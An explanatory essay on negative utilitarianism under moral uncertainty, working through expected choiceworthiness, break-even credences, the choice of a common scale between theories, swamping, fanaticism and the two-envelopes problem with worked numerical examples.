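# Negative utilitarianism under moral uncertainty: how the choice of a common scale decides its influence

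## Moral theories, credences and the missing common unit

Negative utilitarianism is a family of moral views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is the only thing that matters. Someone who finds such a view plausible but is not sure of it must still decide what to do. Philosophers call this doubt about morality itself "moral uncertainty", and it would remain even if the person knew exactly what each option would bring about. The leading proposal for choosing under moral uncertainty treats it like any other uncertainty, by considering how likely each moral theory is to be true and how much the choice matters if it is. This requires putting numbers from different theories on one scale, but the theories do not provide a common scale. How much a modest sympathy for negative utilitarianism should influence a decision depends largely on the scale one picks.

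The calculation uses two quantities. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1. *Choiceworthiness*, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the term in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. Here it is always a number, and a higher number means stronger reasons. The credence in negative utilitarianism is p, and the remaining 1 − p goes to classical utilitarianism unless a case brings in a third theory.

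### Classical and negative utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism equates the value of an outcome with total happiness minus total suffering, h − s. Part of its appeal is that people weigh the two against each other all the time. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (Ord, 2013) gives the example of people sprinting for the bus to reach the theatre, since the evening can be worth the discomfort.

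The opposing idea goes back to Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. The strongest version of this idea is *strict* negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, so that value is −s. (Ord calls it "absolute".) R. N. Smart, who coined the term "negative utilitarianism", pointed out in 1958 that such a view would favour destroying the world, since that would end all suffering. Many philosophers treat this objection as decisive.

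*Weak* negative utilitarianism counts both happiness (h) and suffering (s) but gives suffering X times as much weight, so an outcome's value is h − Xs, with X greater than 1. It attracts people who think relieving suffering is more urgent than increasing happiness but still want to say that a joyful world is better than an empty one.

On *lexical* negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. Its supporters usually have extreme cases in mind. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce, for whom no quantity of fun elsewhere could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. There is also an argument from more general premises, which Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out without endorsing its conclusion. Suppose that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Suppose also that enough of those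 mildly bad lives can always outweigh any number of good ones. Then the one tortured life outweighs any number of good lives too. (Mogensen starts from a weaker first premise, about a large population of tortured lives, and reaches the single life by assuming that any two populations are comparable, that betterness is transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference to a ranking.)

Ord wrote as a critic. Knutsson (2016) calls the essay an inadequate guide to the view that leaves out published work challenging its claims, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* also disputes its reading of Popper. But the classification of views does not depend on Ord's criticism, and neither does the observation, which matters for everything below, that happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If one measures both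 by their moral value, a unit of happiness is by definition as good as a unit of suffering is bad, and weak negative utilitarianism becomes identical to the classical view. Ord therefore thinks that the weak view makes sense only if the unit comes from a person's own wellbeing. The examples below follow that convention, so one unit of happiness is the amount that just compensates a person for one unit of their own suffering.

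### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For each option, take its choiceworthiness on every theory, multiply by the credence in that theory, and add up:

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where C₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The best option is the one with the highest total.

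The formula copies the standard rule for uncertainty about facts, and the case for it rests on their similarity. In *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, Bykvist describes a driver, Julia, who is tempted to speed round a blind corner. There is a 0.2 chance that someone is crossing the road. Speeding is worth −20 if someone is there and 15 if not; driving slowly is worth 10 either way. The expected values are 8 for speeding and 10 for driving slowly, so Julia should drive slowly, even though the road is probably clear.

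MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that moral doubt should be treated like empirical doubt, because the subject matter of a doubt does not normally change how one ought to act on it. A bet on the thousandth digit of π concerns a necessary truth, as moral theories do, but someone who has not worked out the digit should still value the bet by ordinary expected value. They also imagine Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be worth a great deal of trouble for her to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

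The obvious alternative is to follow the theory one finds most likely, but this goes wrong when the stakes are lopsided. Someone with 51% credence that an act is slightly better than the other option, and 49% credence that it is gravely wrong, would have to do it. Another of MacAskill and Ord's cases illustrates the same problem with numbers. A doctor, Susan, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole dose would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100; splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan has equal credence in the view that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and the view that it counts for nothing. Splitting the dose is second best on both views, so nobody who follows a favourite theory would do it. Yet its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, against 50 for each of the other options.

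That sum was easy because the two views differ only about Charlotte. Both include Anne's welfare, and it is natural to suppose that they give it the same weight. Without that shared item, the sum would have no answer.

### Why the numbers can stretch

A moral theory ranks options. If it also ranks gambles between them consistently, the ranking settles only how large one difference in value is compared with another. Under strict negative utilitarianism, for example, three futures containing 0, 10 and 30 units of suffering can be given the values 0, −10 and −30, but equally 0, −1,000 and −3,000, or 5, −5 and −25. On every list, the second gap is twice the first, and getting the middle future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best future and a one-third chance of the worst. The lists all represent the same theory, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings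 can represent the same temperature.

In general, if the function V represents a theory, so does kV + c for any positive number k and any number c. In other words, a theory's values are unique only up to a positive linear rescaling. The constant c doesn't affect which option ranks first under MEC, because it shifts the value of every option by the same amount. The multiplier k makes no difference within the theory, but it determines how much influence the theory has when MEC combines it with another.

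So "more is at stake on this theory than on that one" has no meaning until someone has chosen a scale. This is easy to miss because the formulas above, h − s and −s, look as though they already share one. They do if we stipulate that s has the same moral weight in each. But weak negative utilitarianism with X = 10 can be written as either h − 10s or 0.1h − s. Both rank every outcome and every gamble the same way, yet the first has ten times the influence of the second because its values are ten times as large. Compared with the classical h − s, the first gives happiness the same weight and suffering ten times as much, while the second gives suffering the same weight and happiness a tenth as much.

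### The break-even credence

Suppose two options are on the table. Classical utilitarianism favours the first by d. Negative utilitarianism, in whatever units one happened to write it down, favours the second by e, and k converts those units into classical ones. MEC recommends the second option when

p × k × e > (1 − p) × d.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the *break-even credence*, at which the verdict flips:

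p* = d / (d + ke).

Above p* the negative utilitarian's preferred option wins, and below it the classical utilitarian's does. (If some credence goes to other theories that are indifferent between the two options, only the ratio of the two credences matters, and the flip comes where that ratio is d to ke against the classical view.)

A small example shows how strongly k affects the choice. A foundation can pay for a music festival, which would create 30 units of happiness, or for a pain clinic, which would remove 10 units of suffering. Neither has other effects. On classical utilitarianism, the festival is better by 30 − 10, so d = 20. On strict negative utilitarianism, the clinic is better by 10, so e = 10. The last column shows what a foundation with credence 0.1 in negative utilitarianism would choose.

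| k | Scaled difference, ke | Break-even credence | Choice at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.995 | festival |
| 1 | 10 | 0.667 | festival |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.020 | clinic |

The festival, the clinic and both theories are the same in every row. With k = 0.01, even a foundation that is 99% sure of negative utilitarianism funds the festival. With k = 100, a credence of about 2% in negative utilitarianism is enough for the foundation to fund the clinic.

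Philosophers have used the same reasoning on other questions, usually without writing the formula down. MacAskill and Ord apply it to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400. They think that refusing to pay that sum for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child would still be wrong by common-sense standards, but that this judgment becomes shaky at one in a hundred. They conclude that the stakes are at least 10 times, and perhaps less than 100 times, as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. Those ratios give thresholds of about 10% and 1% (the formula gives 1/11 and 1/101). They call the argument very rough, and it is, but they base the ratio on a case in which people already weigh money against a child's life.

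One can also use the formula to work out k from the value of p at which the choice should change. A trustee who feels sure that the foundation should switch to the clinic once p passes 0.25 has in effect set k at 6, because 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25. Jacob Ross proposed that a comparison between theories amounts to no more than this. On his account, to say that 100 times as much is at stake on one theory as on another is to say, among other things, that one should follow the first theory if one's credence in it is above 0.01.

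### Swamping and fanaticism

Extreme values of k cause two problems. One is *swamping*, in which one theory determines nearly every choice because its numbers are larger, even for someone who mostly believes the other theory. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) gives the standard illustration, using two forms of utilitarianism, one that ranks worlds by total happiness and one that ranks them by average happiness. Suppose a unit of total happiness equals a unit of average happiness, and a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving the average. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times the present average, while average happiness would fall by half the present average. MEC therefore recommends the policy to anyone less than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden adds that multiplying the average view's numbers by something large only changes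 the population size at which one theory stops swamping the other. MacAskill and colleagues report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied such cases in depth, are inclined to accept swamping.

*Fanaticism* is the case where a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes it assigns are enormous or infinite. As k grows, the break-even credence shrinks towards zero, so for any p above zero, some finite k is large enough for negative utilitarianism to determine the choice. In the foundation's case, at a credence of one in a million, a k of two million is enough. The same happens with k fixed at 1 if e is large enough, and total suffering has no obvious upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines a rule as fanatical in general if, for any certain good and any probability, however small, there is some finite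 greater good for which a gamble at that probability is preferable, and likewise for avoiding harms. Maximising expected value is fanatical whenever value is unbounded, so MEC faces a problem that also arises under uncertainty about facts. The problem is more severe with lexical theories, since no finite k represents them.

### Whether any scale is correct

Some philosophers conclude that no value of k is the right one. James Hudson (1989) gave pleasure and self-realisation as an example of two values that plainly could not be compared. In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996), Gracely considered an act that the most likely ethical system modestly supports and a less likely one strongly condemns, and advised acting on the theory most likely to be right. Hedden goes further, doubting that any important sense of "ought" depends on one's moral uncertainty.

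The most general sceptical argument concerns rescaling. If a theory consists only of its ranking of options and gambles, its unit is arbitrary, and there is no fact about how it compares with another theory's unit. Hedden thinks Ross's proposal does not help because it assumes the answers that MEC was meant to provide. For example, the trustee above needed to know when to switch to the clinic before k had a value. Hedden reports having few intuitions about what to do in such cases and suspects that most readers have few too.

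MacAskill and colleagues reply that puzzling cases can prove only that some comparisons fail, and that others look easy. For example, two utilitarians who agree about humans but disagree about whether animals count surely attach the same importance to saving a human life. They answer Hudson with the case of a woman torn equally between a life of pleasure and a life of self-realisation, who could instead have almost all of both. It seems clear that she should take the mixed life, which suggests that people can weigh even these two values when the case is extreme enough. On rescaling, they question the premise that a theory is no more than its ranking. Where two theories really are incomparable, they would still put them on one scale by a rule, such as giving each the same variance (another rule gives each the same range).

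A sceptic can accept that an option wins if it is at least as good as its rival on both theories and better on one, because this verdict doesn't depend on k. For example, classical and negative utilitarians would both want a clinic that relieved pain without reducing happiness. But in the choice between the festival and the clinic, neither option is at least as good as the other on both theories, so anyone who wants to use MEC has to defend a value for k.

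## One man's life, and a whole population, judged by classical and negative utilitarianism

Two simple ways to fix k are to assume that classical and negative utilitarians agree about how good happiness is, or that they agree about how bad suffering is. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, showed with an example that the two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions.

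His example is Jim, who has a relatively pain-free childhood, gets cancer at 23 and suffers for several months before he dies. A classical utilitarian might say that Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and score it at 10 − 1 = 9. A weak negative utilitarian gives more weight to the cancer, which at times caused Jim so much pain that he wished to be dead, and judges that his suffering outweighs his happiness by ten to one. In the notation used so far, h = 10, s = 1 and X = 100.

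The ten-to-one ratio still leaves the negative utilitarian's numbers open. On a shared happiness unit, Jim's happiness is worth 10 on both theories, so his suffering must count for 100 and his life scores −90. On a shared suffering unit, his suffering counts for 1 on both theories, so his happiness must shrink to 0.1 and his life scores −0.9. (The theory that gives −90 is an amplified version of the one that gives −0.9, with the same ranking and ratios but differences in value a hundred times as large.)

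Suppose someone could create a life exactly like Jim's without affecting anyone else, and that not creating it scores 0 on both theories.

| | Shared happiness unit | Shared suffering unit |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | 10 − 100 = −90 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |
| Combined value at p = 0.5 | −40.5 | 4.05 |
| Break-even credence | 9 / (9 + 90) = 1/11 | 9 / (9 + 0.9) = 10/11 |

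For someone with equal credence in the two theories, the life is worth creating if the theories share a unit of suffering but not if they share a unit of happiness. The choice of unit changes the verdict for every credence between about 9% and 91%, a range that includes nearly everyone who takes both theories seriously.

### Effective exchange rates

Combining the two theories produces a new formula for value, which is itself a form of weak negative utilitarianism. The effective exchange rate is how much more suffering counts than happiness in that formula. With a shared happiness unit, the sum is

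(1 − p)(h − s) + p(h − Xs) = h − [1 + p(X − 1)]s

so suffering counts 1 + p(X − 1) times as much as happiness. With X = 100 and p = 0.5, the rate is 50.5. Jim's life has ten times as much happiness as suffering, so the combined verdict turns against it once the rate passes 10, which happens at p = 1/11.

Strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness no value, so it cannot share a happiness unit with any theory that does. It can share a suffering unit:

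(1 − p)(h − s) + p(−s) = (1 − p)h − s

Dividing by 1 − p shows that suffering counts 1/(1 − p) times as much as happiness. For the weak theory on the same unit, this multiplier is 1/(1 − p + p/X), which is slightly lower. With X = 100, it reaches 10 at p = 10/11, as in the table above.

| Credence p | Shared happiness unit, X = 100 | Shared happiness unit, X = 10,000 | Shared suffering unit, strict theory |
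|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 1,001 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 5,001 | 2 |
| 90% | 90.1 | 9,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 9,900 | 100 |

Someone who is 99% sure of classical utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a weak theory with X = 10,000 should, on the shared happiness unit, treat suffering as about 101 times as important as happiness. On the shared suffering unit, someone with 10% credence in the more extreme view that happiness has no value should treat suffering as only 1.11 times as important. They would have to be 99% sure of that view to treat suffering as 100 times as important.

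The results differ because a high X makes suffering count for more on the shared happiness unit, but makes happiness count for less on the shared suffering unit. The first effect has no limit, so a large enough X can make up for any small credence. With a 10% credence, the second effect can remove at most 10% of the value of happiness. Whether the theories agree about happiness or about suffering depends on what their numbers represent, which can't be determined from the algebra.

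### Choices on which the theories agree

The exchange rate matters only when the two theories disagree. Classical utilitarians approve of an option that adds both happiness and suffering if the happiness is greater than the suffering, while weak negative utilitarians approve if the happiness is more than X times the suffering. They therefore disagree only when the ratio of happiness to suffering lies between 1 and X. With X = 100, Jim's ratio of 10 falls in that range. Utilitarians of both kinds would welcome a life with 200 times as much happiness as suffering and reject one with more suffering than happiness.

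Strict negative utilitarians reject any option that adds suffering, however much happiness comes with it, so the range in which they disagree with classical utilitarians has no upper end. Nearly every life contains some suffering, so this range includes nearly every decision to create a person whom classical utilitarians would expect to have a good life.

The two theories don't conflict over a painkiller without side effects, since both recommend it. They also don't conflict over a free concert that gives pleasure and causes no suffering. Strict negative utilitarians are indifferent to the concert, so MEC recommends it at any p below 1.

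Two projects that both theories approve of can compete for the same money. Suppose one clinic would remove 10 units of suffering, and another would remove 8 and add 5 units of happiness. Classical utilitarians prefer the second clinic by 13 to 10, while strict negative utilitarians prefer the first by 10 to 8. If a unit of suffering counts equally in both theories, the break-even credence in strict negative utilitarianism is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

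### The two-envelopes problem

The two units give different exchange rates because averaging a ratio and averaging its reciprocal generally give incompatible answers. In Jim's case at p = 0.5, the badness of suffering measured in happiness is 1 on one theory and 100 on the other, so its average on the shared happiness unit is 50.5. On the shared suffering unit, the goodness of happiness measured in suffering is 1 or 0.01, which averages to 0.505. That makes suffering about twice as important as happiness, since 1/0.505 is 1.98.

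The same arithmetic causes a well-known puzzle about money. One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other. A player picks envelope A and may switch to envelope B before looking inside. If A contains x, then B contains either 2x or x/2 with equal probability, so the expected value of switching appears to be 1.25x. But by the same argument, a player who had picked B should switch to A.

Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces the error in one version of the argument to its unit of measurement. Suppose the envelopes contain $50 and $100, and let x be the amount in envelope A. Switching from A gains $50 if x is $50 and loses $50 if x is $100. Measured in x, the gain is 1 and the loss is only 0.5, but x is twice as large when the player loses. In dollars, each envelope has an expected value of $75. A varying unit can still be safe. For example,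 one can measure each envelope as a share of the total in both, because the expected total is the same whichever envelope contains more. This correctly gives each envelope an expected share of one half.

In Tomasik's moral version, two elephants and a human are about to feel pain, and someone has time to press only one of two buttons, which would spare either the human or both elephants. The person has equal credence in the view that all animals count equally and the view that they count in proportion to their neurons. Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure from an old estimate that he now says is wrong. Helping the elephants is then worth either 2 or 1/2 times as much as helping the human, for an average of 1.25. Helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2 times as much as helping the elephants, which also averages 1.25, so whichever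 button the person plans to press, the other looks better.

The puzzle goes away if the doubt is about facts. Suppose the person is sure that pleasure is what matters and that it consists in the firing of certain neurons. Scientists have measured this firing in humans but not yet in elephants. Creating a happy human for a minute is worth 1, and creating two happy elephants is worth either 1/2 or 2, with equal probability. Choosing the elephants is better by 0.25 in expectation, and switching back to the human loses 0.25. Only the elephants' value is uncertain, so there is only one correct calculation.

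Jim's case can also be recast as uncertainty about facts. Suppose a classical utilitarian knows that Jim had 10 units of happiness but is unsure whether the cancer caused him 1 unit of suffering or 100. At even odds, the expected value of his life is 10 − 50.5 = −40.5, the same as on the shared happiness unit. Suppose instead she knows that Jim had 1 unit of suffering but is unsure whether he had 10 units of happiness or 0.1. The expected value is then 5.05 − 1 = 4.05, the same as on the shared suffering unit. Each calculation is right given the evidence it starts from, and we might be able to learn from Jim's diary or medical records which one applies.

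Tomasik thinks moral uncertainty is different because there is no such fact to find. Multiplying every value on the neuron-counting view by 1,000 would not change any choice its supporters make. But in the choice of whom to create, it raises the human's expected value to 500.5 and the elephants' to 251, so the combined verdict now favours the human.

Tomasik therefore warns against averaging moral views, because the result depends on the scale used. Someone with equal credence in a chicken mattering 2/3 as much as a human and 1/10 as much might average the two and conclude that it matters 0.38 times as much. That calculation holds the value of a human fixed. If the value of a chicken is held fixed instead, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10 chickens, or 5.75 on average, which makes a chicken worth only 0.17 of a human. He would rather let the two views bargain over resources, like factions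 in a parliament.

### Replies from the debate about animals

Donors choosing between helping animals and helping people face this problem, as Holden Karnofsky described in 2018 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Suppose the unit is one improved human life, and an improved chicken life is worth more than 1% of that on an "animal-inclusive" view and nothing on a "human-centric" one. A credence of over 10% in the animal-inclusive view then makes an improved chicken life worth more than 0.1% as much as an improved human life. Farm animals would probably receive a great deal of money as a result, because a dollar can help so many of them. If the unit is one improved chicken life instead, an improved human life is worth fewer than 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. A credence of over 10% in the human-centric view then has practically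 the same effect as certainty in it. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024) proposes keeping the value of human welfare fixed and letting the value of chicken welfare vary. People know from their own experience how bad suffering is, and learning how the brain produces it does not change how bad it seems, just as learning that water is H₂O did not change how important water was. They do not know how similar a chicken's experiences are to their own, but that is mostly a question of fact. Chicken welfare is also unsuitable as the unit of measurement because chickens might not matter at all, and nobody can measure anything in a unit that might be zero.

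Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in the comments that intelligent aliens could use the same argument to fix the value of their own suffering. Humans and aliens who agreed on all the odds would then each give priority to the other species. Someone who did not yet know their own species could predict that, once they found out, they would make sacrifices to benefit the other one, much as a naive player who opens one envelope always pays to swap it. The usual remedy for the envelopes is to start with probabilities for the amounts of money. A player who finds $100 may then no longer think that $50 and $200 are equally likely in the other envelope. Cotton-Barratt asked why one shouldn't also start with probabilities for how intense experiences are. St. Jules answered that humans and aliens form their concepts of suffering from different experiences and so, in effect, hold different ethical theories.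 He doubted that anyone could set up a common scale for both without making an arbitrary choice.

This reply may work for chickens, but it does not help with Jim, who was human. Classical and negative utilitarians can agree about everything he felt, and fixing the value of human welfare leaves open whether to fix the value of his happiness or of his suffering. St. Jules recognises this kind of limit. If an unpleasant experience is equally likely to matter twice or half as much as a preference, then whichever of the two is not held fixed has 1.25 times the expected value of the other. For such cases he suggests calculating with each reference point separately and then using a method that needs no common unit.

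*Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* (2024) advises donors who think that even a modest chance of animals mattering a lot makes animal charities many times better to write out what is at stake on each credible theory, including the theories that favour humans. The post does not treat the two-envelopes problem as a decisive objection to funding animal welfare, and accepts that the argument works for anyone who thinks a human life has about the same value on all the theories. Similarly, a person who is convinced that happiness has the same value for classical and negative utilitarians can correctly use the break-even credence of 1/11 for Jim, but they need to defend that conviction.

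### From one life to a population

Increasing the size of a population favours neither theory if every life in it is like Jim's. Negative utilitarians can point to the enormous amount of suffering in a large population, and classical utilitarians to the even larger amount of happiness. The value of N such lives is 9N on classical utilitarianism and either −90N or −0.9N on the weak negative theory. N cancels out when one solves for the break-even credence, which is still 1/11 or 10/11, as it was for Jim alone.

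The ratio of happiness to suffering does matter. Call it r. The combined verdict favours creating a population when r is higher than the effective exchange rate. With strict negative utilitarianism on a shared suffering unit, this gives a break-even credence of 1 − 1/r. With weak negative utilitarianism on a shared happiness unit, it is (r − 1)/(X − 1), provided that X is larger than r. (If r is larger than X, both theories approve.)

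| Happiness to suffering | Break-even credence, shared suffering unit, strict theory | Break-even credence, shared happiness unit, X = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 to 1 | 90% | 0.09% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 9.99% |

If a population would have 100 times as much happiness as suffering, then on the shared suffering unit one should create it unless one is more than 99% sure that only suffering counts. On the shared happiness unit, a 1% credence in the weak theory is enough to reject creating the population.

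These results require both theories to be linear, so that doubling the population doubles its value. Ord notes that weak negative utilitarians could use a nonlinear function instead of a fixed exchange rate. If, for example, s units of suffering count as s², a population of N people like Jim would be worth 10N − N², which is positive below ten people and negative above ten. Because the negative term grows faster than anything in the classical theory, a large enough population would be bad for any p above zero and any fixed scale. Size also matters indirectly if it changes r, for instance because overcrowding makes people less happy.

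### Total and average utilitarianism

Population size matters much more when the doubt is between total and average utilitarianism. In Hedden's example, where the population grows from 6 to 24 billion and average happiness halves, the total view's stakes are 12 billion times the average view's. The break-even formula then gives 12 billion / (12 billion + 1), or Hedden's figure of 99.9999999916%. Multiplying the average view's numbers by 12 billion would make the stakes equal. But the same multiplier would not work if the population began at 60 billion and again quadrupled, because the total view's stakes would be ten times as high and the average view's would not change.

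Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, show that this is a general pattern. One of their cases adds a single person whose life is good but below average. If that person's wellbeing is 10 and everyone else's averages 50, the addition is worth 10 on the total view, no matter how many other people there are. On the average view, it lowers the average by 4 if there are 9 other people, but by only 0.004 if there are 9,999. As long as the scale does not depend on population size, the total view determines the choice once the population is large enough, even for someone with very little credence in it.

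The contrast is less sharp when a large number of people exist whatever one does. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory additive if the value of a world is a sum of separate contributions from each individual. Total utilitarianism is additive. Average utilitarianism is not, but they show that it has the same implications as an additive theory when the unaffected "background population" is large enough. To see why, suppose B people with average welfare a already exist, and someone adds n people with welfare w. The average changes by n(w − a)/(B + n). When n is much smaller than B, this is nearly proportional to n, so doubling the number of new people almost doubles the stakes on both views.

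Greaves and Ord also use an example about human extinction to compare the total view with a "person-affecting" view that gives no weight to future people. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion people per century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. In expectation, this would save 700 million future lives, while the present generation would lose wellbeing equivalent to 7 million lives. If both views give the same value to the wellbeing of people alive today, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. A credence of about 1% in the total view is then enough to justify the sacrifice. If the expected future were ten times as long, the ratio would be 999.

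Greaves and Ord defend such results by comparing them to insuring a house against a disaster that will probably never happen. They also argue that an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or a closely related view. They acknowledge that some readers will reasonably see the results as a reason to reject MEC.

Greaves and Ord also explain that a rival theory can avoid being swamped in the extinction case only if it favours the riskier option more and more strongly, without limit, as the possible future population grows. They doubt that any serious theory outside their analysis does this. Strict negative utilitarianism, which they do not analyse, does so whenever future lives contain suffering, because a larger future contains proportionally more of it. Weak negative utilitarianism does so only if those lives contain less than X times as much happiness as suffering.

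The nearest comparison in their paper is with "critical-level" theories, on which an extra life adds its wellbeing minus some fixed amount α. The total view is the case where α is zero. A person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level theory can treat this as 50% credence in a single theory with a critical level of α/5. The two theories combine into a compromise of the same form, just as classical and negative utilitarianism combine into a single exchange rate, and here too neither theory swamps the other because of population size.

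In the extinction example, suppose each of the 700 million expected lives has 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and ignore the small loss to people alive today. If both theories use the same unit of suffering, saving those lives is worth 6.3 billion units on classical utilitarianism and −0.7 billion on strict negative utilitarianism. If the future is ten times as long, the figures become 63 billion and −7 billion. The break-even credence in negative utilitarianism is 90% in both cases.

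## A utilitarian who stops counting happiness: what could fix the exchange rate between theories

Suppose a classical utilitarian, Mira, is coming to believe that only suffering matters. Her change of mind could be that happiness no longer counts, while suffering is as bad as she always thought. Or it could be that suffering is far worse than she thought, so bad that it now seems wrong to weigh happiness against it at all. Both descriptions lead to strict negative utilitarianism, but they imply different exchange rates between it and her old view. Suppose she could create a life like Jim's, with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, which is worth 9 on her old view. If suffering is as bad as before, the life is worth −1 on her new view, and she should create it unless her credence in that view is above 90%. If suffering is a hundred times worse than she thought, the life is worth −100,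 and a credence of just over 8% is enough to reject it.

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, could make one of these descriptions the correct one.

### Losing a source of value

MacAskill and colleagues start from what they call varied-extension cases, pairs of theories that differ only in which things they count. The two utilitarians who disagree about whether animals count are an example. Suppose the one who includes animals gives an animal's life half the value of a human's. Since they agree about humans, a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both views. Adding 800 animals leaves it at 100 on the humans-only view and raises it to 500 on the other. But a rule that gave both theories the same range would shrink the 500 to 100, and the 100 humans would then be worth only 20 on the view that includes animals.

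Strict negative utilitarianism is related to the classical view in the same way. A world with 100 units of suffering and nothing else is worth −100 on both views. Adding 500 units of happiness leaves its value at −100 on the strict view but raises it to 400 on the classical one. The two views disagree only about the value of happiness, so the argument favours using the same unit of suffering for both.

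Their story about a man called Meursault supports the same conclusion. He starts with common-sense morality and gradually comes to believe that nothing matters. He first decides that art and literature have no value in themselves, then that he has no reason to care about other people, and finally that even his own happiness is neutral. He becomes more despondent with each step, and it seems reasonable for him to think that less and less is at stake. Some philosophers would instead give every theory equal stakes, so that each has equal influence. Then Meursault's own happiness would have to become more important whenever he gave up something else, until the last step, when the stakes would suddenly fall to nothing. Mira's change of mind looks like one of his steps. If she later stopped caring about suffering too, she would also believe that nothing matters, and with a shared suffering unit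 the stakes would shrink with each step.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), describes a similar case. Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Let p be her credence that only pleasure counts, and let a unit of beauty be the amount worth as much as a unit of pleasure if both count. She can value an option at its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty. Replacing pleasure with suffering and beauty with happiness gives (1 − p)h − s, the formula for the strict theory on a shared suffering unit.

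Tarsney adds that Clara must have no doubts about pleasure itself. For example, she might think that pleasure is objectively good if it is the only good, but that if beauty counts as well, value is just whatever people care about. In that case she has no obvious reason to give pleasure the same value on both theories. The same would be true of Mira if suffering were bad for different reasons on her two theories.

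How Mira changed her mind also matters. MacAskill and colleagues need to show only that Meursault's beliefs are reasonable, since one reasonable exception refutes a rule that forbids it. They don't show that everyone who drops a value must think as he does. A person who became a negative utilitarian after working with torture survivors might say that she had never understood how bad suffering could be, and she has no obvious reason to keep her old estimate of it. The shared suffering unit suits someone who has come to doubt the value of happiness, but it is much less clear that it suits her.

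### When both theories count happiness

Suppose Mira moves only as far as weak negative utilitarianism, with suffering counting 100 times as much as happiness. The varied-extension argument no longer helps, because her old and new theories count the same things and differ only in how they weigh them.

MacAskill and colleagues find the same difficulty with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They see no principled way to tell whether prioritarians care more than utilitarians about the badly off or less about the well off. To illustrate, they suppose that prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length in years, and that Annie and Betty, who are the same age, will each live another 9 years if someone saves her. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that the second rescue adds as much value as the first, but using this agreement to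 set an exchange rate gives different results at different ages. If Annie and Betty are 16, each rescue is worth 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, so 9 utilitarian units equal 1 prioritarian unit. If they are 64, each rescue is worth 9 to a utilitarian and √73 − √64, or about 0.5, to a prioritarian, so about 18 utilitarian units equal 1 prioritarian unit.

The example refutes a proposal by Andrew Sepielli, who has since withdrawn it. He suggested that when two theories agree on how one difference in value compares with another, we should treat each difference as the same size in both theories. This is a *common-ground* account, one that bases comparisons between theories on something they share.

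The problem is even clearer with classical and weak negative utilitarianism. Take three worlds with 0, 10 and 20 units of happiness and no suffering. Both theories imply that the two gaps in value are equal, so Sepielli's proposal makes a unit of happiness count equally in both. By the same reasoning, three worlds with 0, 10 and 20 units of suffering and no happiness make a unit of suffering count equally in both. With X = 100, the two resulting exchange rates between the theories differ by a factor of 100.

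The proposal fails even for strict negative utilitarianism. Suppose each new life contains 1 unit of suffering and half a unit of happiness. Both theories agree that each such life makes things worse by the same amount as the last, but that amount is 0.5 on the classical theory and 1 on the strict one. Setting the two amounts equal would make a unit of suffering count half as much on the strict theory as on the classical one, whereas worlds that contain only suffering imply that it counts equally on both.

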